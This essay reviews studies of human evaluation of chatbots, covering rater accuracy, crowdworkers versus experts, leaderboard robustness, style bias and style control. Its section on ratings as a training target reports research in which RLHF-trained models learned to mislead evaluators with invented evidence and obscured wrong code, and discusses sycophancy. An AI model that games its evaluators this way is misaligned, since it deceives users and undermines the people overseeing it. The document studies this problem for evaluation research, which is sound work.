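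The 0.86 figure is probably too high. Any shift that comes from compression moves neighbouring models together, so it cannot swap them. Jha's own check also suggests an overestimate. When Jha resampled the comparisons, the two groups' rankings differed 28% of the time, which matched the calculation for six evenly spaced models. But the real models were unevenly spaced. Two were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha put the chance of that pair alone swapping at 38%. Applying the same calculation to all the real gaps gives about 60%, roughly double the resampled figure. However, resampling starts from two groups that happened to agree on the order, so it may understate the risk from hiring a new group. A ten-model ranking with gaps of 2 points is still fragile, but 0.86 is a rough estimate from six models.

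In Jha's results, the majority labels of crowdworkers and experts differed about equally often for closely matched language models (48%) and widely separated ones (51%), whereas Thurstone's model predicts less disagreement when one language model is much better than the other. This may be partly because models far apart on average can still write similar responses to a particular request. The figures also include comparisons where one group was itself split. Still, if close calls were the main source of disagreement, one would expect at least somewhat less of it for widely separated models. The similar rates suggest that the two groups often wanted different things, which extra votes from either group would not resolve.

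In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), Zhao, Rush and Goyal examined how much careless voting affects rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where unpaid visitors type a request and vote on two anonymous responses. They took about 55,000 real votes on 64 models, replaced some of them with random votes, and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

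Replacing 10% of votes with coin flips should shrink every lead by 10% without changing the order of the models. The changes in rank must therefore come mainly from chance, among models that had similar scores and few votes each. The model that rose five places with 10% random votes had fallen two places with 5%, which is also what we would expect from chance. A larger sample would reduce these changes.

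It would not help against votes that all favour one model. Zhao and colleagues also simulated a developer who votes for its own model in 10% of the data, the same share as the random votes. These errors all pointed the same way, and their effect was consistent. The model that random votes had left at 21st rose to 17th, and the one that had fallen to 41st rose to 29th.

Careless votes are hard to remove afterwards because honest raters also disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science undergraduates clear criteria and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement never exceeded 0.28 on any criterion, including reasoning and organisation. Filtering people by agreement would therefore remove careful raters too. The researchers suggest comparing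 each person's overall ranking of the models instead, since people who differ on single responses tend to agree more about which models are better.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and under the Bradley-Terry model such a loss lowers a strong model's score far more than a loss to a close rival. On MT-bench, a set of 80 designed questions with expert raters, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

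Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and careful questions made the MT-bench ranking more robust. The questions, or the gaps between the six models, probably mattered more than the experts, because the ranking was also fairly robust when a language model did the judging. In that case, it took removing 40 of 2,400 votes to change the top model. When they ran the same test on professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. The score decides who wins a basketball game, so a ranking can be this fragile without any rater error, because the two leaders are close.

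## Rater skill: what experts see that crowdworkers miss

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot what to take for a headache. Response A is warm and well organised. It suggests water, rest, a dark room and ibuprofen with food, and lists the symptoms that call for a doctor. Response B is two plain sentences that recommend paracetamol and tell the person to let their clinic know if they need it for more than a few days. B is better because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

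### Noticing, knowing and weighing

To prefer B for the right reason, a rater must notice that A recommends ibuprofen to a person on warfarin. A rater who skims may miss this, because the ibuprofen is in the middle of an otherwise sensible list and the warfarin is mentioned only in the request.

The rater must also know that the combination is dangerous. A careful reader without medical training can see both words and find nothing wrong, since supermarkets sell ibuprofen. A web search would reveal the danger within a minute, but this reader has no more reason to look up the ibuprofen than to look up the dark room.

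Finally, the rater must give the flaw the right weight. Someone who half remembers that ibuprofen and blood thinners shouldn't be taken together may count the flaw as one slip in an otherwise fuller answer and still choose A, whereas a pharmacist would choose B for that reason alone. The rater may also dismiss B's advice to tell the clinic as needless hedging, although regular paracetamol can strengthen the effect of warfarin.

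These steps connect directly to rater accuracy, q. Let n be the probability that a rater notices the flaw, k the probability that a rater who has noticed it knows it is a flaw, and v the probability that a rater who knows this weighs it correctly. If a rater who fails at any step tosses a coin, then

q = nkv + (1 − nkv)/2, so 2q − 1 = nkv

Rater error therefore multiplies a model's lead by the product of the three probabilities. For a rater with n = 0.8, k = 0.5 and v = 0.9, the product is 0.36 and q is 0.68. Enough time to notice every flaw would raise q only to about 0.73, whereas a specialist's knowledge (k = 0.95) with no extra time would raise it to 0.84. These inputs are invented, but any rater who recognises half the flaws they notice cannot exceed 75% accuracy, however slowly they read.

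The coin-toss assumption is also generous. A rater who misses the problem with ibuprofen will probably choose A because it looks more complete. On pairs like this one, q would then be just nkv, or 0.36, and the crowd would reliably pick the worse response.

### Stories and translations in 2021

Most comparisons of rater groups don't separate the three steps, though some contain clues. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska et al., 2021) compared Mechanical Turk workers' ratings of short stories with English teachers' ratings. Users of a Reddit writing forum had written 200 of the stories, and GPT-2, an early language model that often strayed from its topic, had written 200 from the same prompts. The workers lived in English-speaking countries and had approval rates above 90% on at least 1,000 tasks. Three workers rated each story from 1 to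 5 on several qualities, for 20 cents a story. Three teachers rated all 400.

| Raters and set-up | Relevance, human stories | Relevance, GPT-2 stories | Coherence, human stories | Coherence, GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 |
| Workers, both stories together | 3.49 | 2.70 | 3.83 | 3.39 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 3.82 | 2.54 | 4.38 | 3.73 |

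The ranges in the first row come from three repeats on different days, each with new workers. Depending on the day, workers could have rated GPT-2's stories about as relevant to their prompts as the human ones.

Readers need no special training to see that a story doesn't follow its prompt, and the teachers called relevance the easiest quality to judge in GPT-2's stories. Lack of knowledge therefore does not explain the workers' scores well. When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, the gap between their scores for the two was about three-fifths as large as the teachers' gap on relevance and two-thirds as large on coherence. Much of the original failure must have been calibration, because each group of workers had seen only one kind of story, while the teachers had already rated 200 human stories before they rated GPT-2's.

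Some workers may not have read the stories. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds per story. The workers who rated GPT-2's stories took less time on average than those who had rated the human ones, but the teachers slowed down, from 70 seconds for a human story to 87 for one by GPT-2. They reported trying to work out what the writer could have meant by the strange passages. The study is therefore better evidence about whether raters notice problems in a story than about how much expertise they have. The researchers had found these teachers through their own contacts, but three certified teachers hired on Upwork gave similar results.

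Translation is a better test of knowledge, because a translation can read well and still be wrong. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected ratings of ten translations of the same news texts in each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. Some translations were by human translators and the rest by machine-translation systems. Crowdworkers and professional translators could both see the source text, and they scored each passage on the same 0-to-6 scale.

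For Chinese to English, the professionals gave the two human translations 4.34 and 4.29, and the best machine system 4.03. The crowdworkers put a machine system first, at 5.11, and the human translations second and seventh. The professionals' scores separated 44 pairs of translations. The crowdworkers put only 27 of those pairs in the same order, compared with about 22 expected from guessing.

For English to German, the crowdworkers ordered 42 of 45 pairs as the professionals did. The professionals' scores spanned 1.84 points for German and only 0.45 for Chinese to English, so the crowdworkers may have succeeded where the differences were large and failed where they were small, though the workers and languages also differed. The crowdworkers' German scores spanned just 0.46 points. Each passage received one crowdworker rating and three professional ratings, but this cannot explain the crowdworkers'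 narrow range, because extra random error would tend to spread their averages out.

Two of the three misordered German pairs involved the same human translation, which linguists had reworded as freely as they could. The professionals scored it 4.32, above every machine system, but the crowdworkers scored it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to check. These workers probably noticed that the wording departed from the source and mistook a legitimate choice for a fault. This kind of mistake can rank a better translation below a worse one, which the narrow range of scores cannot do.

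A professional background does not guarantee the right answer either. In the translation competition that supplied the texts, a mixed group of researchers and translators ranked the English-to-German translations using a different scale, and they placed the reworded translation last of the ten.

The crowdworkers were also more lenient. Their average scores were around 5, while the professionals' were mostly around 4. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes the same pattern in an earlier study by Castilho and colleagues. Across 11 languages, crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did, and corrected very little. Raters who see fewer flaws give higher scores, and when every system scores high, it is harder to tell them apart.

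### The same sentence, read differently

Language models now make far fewer obvious blunders than GPT-2 did, but their remaining faults can be subtle. In a supportive conversation, the fault may be a single sentence that sounds kind but dismisses the other person. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared three communication experts with crowdworkers on 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The raters answered 21 questions from four rating schemes, three from earlier papers and one new. One question in the new scheme asked how far the supporter had validated the other person's emotions.

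The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each answer "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50% of items by chance, so agreement on 70% gives a κ of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If both answer "yes" 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% by chance, so agreement on 85% gives a κ of only 0.17. For rating scales, Kumar and colleagues used a weighted κ, which penalizes near misses less than large disagreements.

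The median κ was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts' median rating, even though a median rating is usually more stable than any one expert's. The crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

In one conversation, a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts read this as dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something everybody has. All four crowdworkers noticed the sentence, but only one agreed with the experts. Of the other three, one thought it validated the person's feelings, one thought it encouraged them to say more, and one thought it showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations where the experts judged a response dismissive, at least one crowdworker read it as validating or understanding, whereas no two experts ever disagreed in this way.

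Another supporter asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" Experts and a crowdworker agreed that this explored the person's situation, but they weighed it differently. The experts called it weak because it passed the work of support on to somebody else, while the crowdworker gave it the top score.

After an hour of training on one rating scheme, crowdworkers hired through Upwork still fell short of experts at judging whether a response explored the person's feelings. Their κ with the experts was 0.51, while pairs of experts reached 0.74 to 0.84. But on whether a response expressed warmth or concern, the same workers agreed with the experts' median rating (0.70) more than the experts agreed with one another (0.35 to 0.56). Most people can presumably recognise warmth without training.

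Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, found a similar dependence on the task. Crowdworkers, students and an expert each labelled 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, they chose which topics a sentence discussed, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was favourable. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the thing reviewed. The researchers trained models on each group's labels and tested them on sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled. They scored the models by F1, a mark out of 100 that falls for both wrong and missed labels.

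The source of the labels made little difference on the easier task. A Llama model scored 85.6 when fine-tuned on the crowdworkers' labels, 85.7 on the students' and 86.4 on the expert's. On the harder task it scored 65.5, 69.3 and 71.5, and another model's scores with the crowdworkers' and the expert's labels differed by almost 13 points. Training tends to average out scattered mistakes, so these scores understate how often individual workers erred. The expert also had an advantage, because they corrected labels from an earlier project instead of writing new ones.

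The harder task requires little knowledge of restaurants. The crowdworkers marked phrases that were too long, or split one name into several, because they had not mastered the labelling convention. The expert's skill came from practice at the task, and a developer could give crowdworkers some of that practice. More schooling was no substitute for it. Two of the students misread the instructions for the easier task and marked every unmentioned topic as "neutral", so the students agreed with each other less than the crowdworkers did. However, the crowdworkers had seen a warning that the researchers added after the students' mistake.

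### How closely expertise must match the question

A rater who lacks subject knowledge can search the web, but this may help little. *GPQA* by Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) presents multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer by searching. People who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in the question's field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite free use of the web and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

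These figures give a rough value of q. If people know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess on the rest, they score k + (1 − k)/4, which makes k about 0.53 for the specialists and 0.12 for the others. If each group then compared one right and one wrong answer, again guessing when they didn't know, the specialists would pick the right one 77% of the time and the others 56%. A true win rate of 60% would appear as 55.3% in the specialists' judgements and 51.2% in the others'. Detecting it would take roughly 690 independent comparisons by the specialists or about 13,600 by the others.

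Most requests to a chatbot are easier to look up than these questions, so 56% is closer to a worst case than to a typical value. A full response also shows some reasoning, which might help or mislead an outsider. But the outsiders in GPQA were bright, motivated and accustomed to research. For questions like these, requiring raters to hold a doctorate would do little good unless it was in the right subject.

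It is less clear how closely a rater's expertise must match the subject. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied long reports that AI systems wrote from the scientific literature to answer computer science questions. They hired five raters with advanced degrees through Upwork. In the near-expert condition, the raters chose existing questions within or close to their field. In the deep-expert condition, they wrote new questions about topics they knew in depth, usually from their own research. The researchers compared the raters' verdicts with those of a language model judge.

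When the model judged which of two reports was better overall, it agreed with near-experts on 65% of pairs and with deep experts on 57%. Hwang and colleagues concluded that the model resembled a general researcher more than a true specialist. The direction of the difference is plausible, but there were only 60 near-expert pairs and 75 deep-expert pairs. Even if every pair were independent, the difference of about 8 points would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The two conditions also differed in their questions, one of the systems, and some of the raters.

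When the deep experts disagreed with the model, they may have been right, wrong or simply more particular, so agreement with the model doesn't measure accuracy. In a follow-up, the researchers showed raters the cases where the model disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant, along with the model's reasons. Near-experts and deep experts both stuck to their own answer in 15% to 17% of cases. In the other cases, near-experts tended to accept that the model was right, whereas deep experts tended to call the difference subjective.

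There are at least two ways to read that. Deep experts may have known enough to see that a short argument did not settle the matter, while near-experts accepted a confident explanation. Or the model may have been correct, and deep experts may have been reluctant to say so about their own topic. Distinguishing between these would require questions with established answers, which this kind of report seldom has. Omissions are harder to spot than false claims because there is nothing on the page to check, but the design does guarantee that a person who wrote the question knows what they wanted to find out, and so can notice when a report leaves it out.

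### Trained writers and general readers

Trained readers and other readers can reach opposite verdicts on fiction, which has no answer key. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Three language models from 2024 received the same instructions and examples. The writers and 516 college-educated people recruited online then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

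The published odds ratios imply that MFA-trained readers preferred the AI passages for writing quality about 27% of the time, and general readers about 57% of the time. After the researchers trained GPT-4o, one of the three models, on the complete works of each of 30 authors, MFA-trained readers preferred its passages 58% of the time and general readers 70% of the time.

The trained readers reversed their preference when the prose changed, so they were probably not just loyal to human writing or to the style of writing programmes. Relative to the human writers, the trained model scored about 230 Elo points higher than the prompted models among MFA-trained readers, but only about 95 points higher among general readers. These figures are rough because the two stages covered different numbers of models and authors. Even so, a developer who asked only general readers would have recorded less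 than half of the improvement.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons readers gave in what appears to be the same experiment. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. Expert readers wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and how the syntax or imagery served the meaning. In the 2025 paper, clichés accounted for part of the trained readers' dislike of the prompted passages, and it takes a good deal of reading to find a familiar phrase tired.

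The general readers were not necessarily wrong. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares earlier studies of AI fiction and poetry, and finds that the preference for AI or human writing tends to depend on who is reading. Average readers favoured AI in two studies, and literary experts favoured the human writers in two others. The human writers also differed between studies, so the audience cannot explain everything. The paper identifies a group of readers, mostly without literary training, who consistently value accessible prose and rich vocabulary, which looks more like a taste than a failure to notice something.

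In the 2025 experiment, however, general readers barely agreed with each other on the quality of the prompted passages (κ = 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the MFA-trained readers). The 57% win rate among general readers reflects a real average preference, but it is little help in predicting what any one reader will like.

### What disagreement can reveal

The experts in all these studies also disagreed with one another. Those who judged research reports in Hwang and colleagues' main experiment gave the same verdict only 55% of the time, counting a tie as a separate verdict, and the experts in Jha's data gave the same label half the time. Freitag and colleagues' professional translators marked errors in similar amounts of text, but their overall error scores were up to about 30% above or below the average. If a developer treats expert labels as the truth, some of the crowdworkers' apparent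 error will come from the experts' inconsistency.

Some of that inconsistency is ordinary error. Karpinska and colleagues had two teachers review 60 of their sharpest disagreements together. The teachers first rated the stories again without seeing their old scores, and in about a fifth of cases one of them contradicted their own earlier rating. In other cases, one teacher had lacked general knowledge needed to follow the story. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the cases. The remaining disagreements were due to differences in how strict the teachers were.

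Other disagreements come from the question itself. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 published political science studies. Each task was to decide whether a text was an example of some concept, such as negative campaigning or emotive rhetoric. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, independently labelled 100 texts per study, with written rules but no practice or discussion. Thirteen language models did the same. Then 165 crowdworkers each labelled 20 texts from one study.

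The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha (α), a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters. Among the three students, alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to about zero for emotive rhetoric. The crowdworkers agreed with the students less than most of the language models did, which fits the earlier comparisons. But two randomly drawn crowd labels were 10 percentage points more likely to differ on texts that divided the students than on texts where the students were unanimous, a pattern that carelessness alone would not produce.

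Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the rules for one task, which concerned references to an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from an α of 0.27 to 0.64. The students' knowledge of politics can hardly have changed, so most of the earlier disagreement must have come from the rules. But a rule can be easy to apply and still fail to capture what the task is meant to measure, as when raters simply count a keyword and agree almost perfectly.

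Experts cannot always write down the rules they follow. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model reproduce the scores that nine professionals each gave business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The model was given each expert's professional background, and adding the expert's own account of their criteria made the match worse for seven of the nine. The experts may rely on judgement they cannot put into words, or may have rationalised their scores afterwards. The method for adapting the model was also fairly crude, so some of the mismatch could come from the model rather than the experts' accounts.

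Experts can also deliberately weigh the same qualities differently. In Hwang and colleagues' study, one rater's preferences followed their own marks for relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. They differed even though neither had missed anything. A scientist checking a claim and a student getting to know a field might reasonably want different reports.

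Of the three steps, weighing is the main one where raters can legitimately differ in taste. Whether A recommends ibuprofen, and whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, are matters of fact. A developer could separate errors from differences in taste by pointing out the disputed feature to both raters, supplying any missing facts, and asking them to choose again. If the rater without medical training now switches to B, the original choice was an error. If two people still differ over a plain answer and a chatty one, they probably have different preferences, and an average would describe neither person's. The check is imperfect because raters may switch out of deference, as the near-experts perhaps did.

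A rater can also weigh an answer's qualities badly. Someone who understands the bleeding risk and still prefers A for its friendly tone is giving poor advice to the person who asked. In medicine, law, code, mathematics and translation, an error can do harm that the person asking won't see until later, so the choice of rater should depend on the subject. For simple labels with clear rules, the restaurant reviews suggest that crowdworkers can do about as well as anyone.

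Emotional support falls between these cases. Some of Kumar and colleagues' conversations came with ratings from the people who had asked for help. On six of the nine questions that allowed the comparison, crowdworkers came closer to those people's ratings than experts did, with a median κ of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers and the people seeking help may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar without any shared insight. But people have some authority on whether a reply made them feel understood. Experts can better judge whether the reply followed practices that usually help, so a developer who wants to know both should ask both the people seeking help and the experts, and report their answers separately.

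## What raters reward when they cannot judge the substance

A rater who misses the danger in the ibuprofen answer and chooses it because it looks more complete has judged which answer looks like someone knowledgeable wrote it, which is easier than answering the developer's question.

When raters cannot judge whether an answer is correct, they judge it by surface cues instead, which psychologists call substitution. These cues are features a rater can see without checking the content, such as length, formatting, fluency or a confident tone. Relying on them is often sensible, because people who know a subject tend to write about it more fully and confidently. A cue works well as long as it correlates with correctness. But most raters who lack the skill to check the content rely on the same cues, so a cue that misleads one of them will bias the others in the same direction.

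Let s be the share of comparisons in which raters judge the substance correctly. Suppose that in the rest they follow style, which favours model A in a share t of comparisons. Then

w − 1/2 = s(p − 1/2) + (1 − s)(t − 1/2)

The measured lead is a weighted average of the lead in substance and the lead in style. Harder requests lower s, the weight on substance, so style counts for more. When s is 0.5, a model that is worse in substance needs an equally large lead in style to tie. When s is 0.2, it needs a style lead only a quarter as large, and anything more puts it first, as in the earlier example of a better model that narrowly lost.

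A position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argues that raters often have no opinion until someone asks for one, and then form it from whatever the context suggests. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned systematically in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Judgements of harm depend more on values than judgements of fact do, so the effect may differ in size for factual questions, but the finding is a reason not to treat unsure raters' votes as random noise.

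### Three experiments from 2023

The most direct way to test for substitution is to give raters answers with known flaws. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, took 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answer each question in twelve ways, and they edited by hand any answers that did not follow the instructions. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long. Some were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some were factually correct but had spelling or grammar mistakes.

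The raters were 377 Mechanical Turk workers, each with an approval rate of at least 99% on more than 5,000 tasks, and 20 "experts" with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The experts judged a sample of 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Five of the twelve versions received these Elo scores.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
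| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Crowdworkers gave more weight to an extra 50 words than to factual accuracy. They rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones (equivalent to a 58% win rate), while experts rated the short correct answers 137 points higher (69%). The experts' scores are rough because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, but the gap between the long correct answers and the long wrong ones is too large to be due to chance. The gap corresponds to the correct answers winning 83% of comparisons among experts and 59% among crowdworkers. Because the correct answer is better in every such pair, these win rates also estimate rater accuracy,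 with a tie counted as half.

Wu and Aji then asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, the crowdworkers' judgements gave short correct answers an Elo rating of 963 and short answers with major errors 955. An 8-point lead corresponds to winning about 51% of comparisons, so even when asked about accuracy separately, the workers did little better than guessing.

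The workers probably knew enough to judge the answers. One of the answers with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day as a remedy for stress, which most adults would recognize as bad advice. The interface blocked submission for only 20 seconds, while reading two 100-word answers takes closer to a minute, so some workers probably voted without reading that recommendation. Raters can rely on surface cues because they lack expertise or because they haven't read the answers, and the votes look the same in either case.

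Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors from people who are looking for them. They gave several models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked errors in the responses. The researchers also checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

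The crowdworkers marked factual errors least often in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found them most often. The researchers found errors in 24.6% of these responses, while the crowdworkers marked errors in 2.2%. The figures were 20.3% and 4.3% for responses written without either instruction, and 12.5% and 7.1% for the cautious responses.

The researchers' own ranking could be partly due to chance, since they checked 300 examples spread over five kinds of instruction, or about 60 for each. They also knew what they were testing. But chance cannot explain how few errors the crowdworkers found in the authoritative responses. How the votes were combined may explain some of this. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues counted an error only if most of an output's raters had marked it, and they used a similar set-up here, so an error that only one worker in four noticed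 would not have been counted.

These workers were probably not careless in the way that gold questions detect. In the first experiment, the researchers included some responses written for a different request, and workers rated them below the proper response over 97% of the time. Workers also marked these misplaced responses as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have formed a general impression first and then let it influence their search for errors. If so, a confident opening could make them less likely to notice errors later in a response.

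Separate ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. That figure alone is weak evidence of bias, because good answers may also sound more assured. The error counts are better evidence because workers had to say whether claims were true.

In 2023, many developers were training small open models to copy ChatGPT's answers, hoping to match it cheaply. For the third experiment, reported in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built such copies and asked 71 Mechanical Turk workers to compare them with ChatGPT on 255 requests. The workers rated about 70% of the best copy's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better, an apparent success that surprised the researchers.

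Tests with fixed answers gave different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training on ChatGPT's conversations and 15 afterwards. The model had instead learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. The share of its outputs that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

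One request was to explain how actor-critic methods, a family of techniques for training AI systems by reward, improve on an older method called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the copy both wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the copy's was completely wrong. Someone who has never studied the subject has almost no basis for choosing between them.

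The 70% figure includes ties, so it isn't a win rate. The researchers had also removed coding requests, which the workers could not review reliably, while the fixed tests included code. Part of the disagreement between ratings and tests may come from this difference in questions. The workers could still detect some differences in capability, since their ratings, like the test scores, rose when the researchers started from a larger model.

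Copying ChatGPT's style brings t close to 1/2, so the style term nearly disappears and raters see only the lead in substance, multiplied by s. Before small open models did this, ChatGPT was ahead of them in both style and substance, so raters who noticed only style would still have ranked it correctly. Some of the raters' apparent skill in earlier comparisons probably came from this coincidence, but style stopped being evidence of substance once it became easy to copy.

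### When ratings become the training target

Developers also use raters' choices to train models through RLHF. The preference model will learn any feature that helps it predict those choices, even if that feature has nothing to do with correctness. If sounding right is easier for the language model to learn than being right, its early gains will come mostly from sounding right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which a bias in preference data towards uncritical agreement with the user carries over to a model's behaviour.

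Training a model on ratings that reward an assured tone damages the measure as well as the model. Before training, that tone may be a fair sign of knowledge. Afterwards, the model may use it for everything, so raters who rely on it become less accurate even though they judge the same way as before.

The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Its evaluators judged whether a single response was correct, rather than comparing two. For the reading task, 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to check an answer, and the argument for it, against a story. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), so an ordinary reader could get through about a fifth of one in that time. For the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten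 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues compared the same models before and after RLHF. On the reading task, they tried two preference models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. On the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

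| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong responses approved before | Wrong responses approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct responses barely changed. In the second reading set-up, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. Evaluators were trying, since readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

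On the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about scientific publishing because of its statistics, which the model had invented. On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on the tests they wrote. One of these programs passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

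When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct responses and misled evaluators much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training itself.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later raised serious doubts about that reward. They examined the code and found that the preference models had never seen the stories. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. It could not learn to answer correctly, and its reward did not depend on correctness, so it could only learn to be persuasive.

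Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, but they supplied the full story to both models, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in the original training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. The missing text therefore explains why the original model learned so little, but the choice of model or the prompting must have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

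According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic because human evaluators cannot read everything either. This defence has some merit, since the evaluators had three minutes for 4,000 words. But even a hurried person can look for the relevant passage, which a preference model cannot do without the story.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original result about the evaluators therefore still stands. People with a reason to be accurate approved far more wrong responses once a model had learned to sound right. It is much less certain that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive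 exists but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

### Taking style out of the scores

If style biases votes, a leaderboard can try to estimate its effect and subtract it. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced such a correction for length and Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists). The correction changed the ranking, according to *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the organisation behind the site.

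The method extends the Bradley-Terry model. In its usual statistical form, each model has a strength β, and the probability that A beats B is

1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Style control adds terms for the two responses in each comparison:

1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …))

Here the covariates x₁ and x₂ might be the differences in length and in the number of formatting elements. The fit estimates their unknown weights γ together with the strengths. It can separate the two because a model's answers vary in length and formatting. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the fit gives length a positive weight and attributes only the remaining advantage to the model's strength.

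Suppose model A wins 60% of comparisons. The natural logarithm of its odds of winning is 0.41. If A usually writes longer answers, and length accounts for 0.25 of that 0.41, the remaining 0.16 corresponds to a win rate of 54%. A's lead falls from 70 Elo points to about 27.

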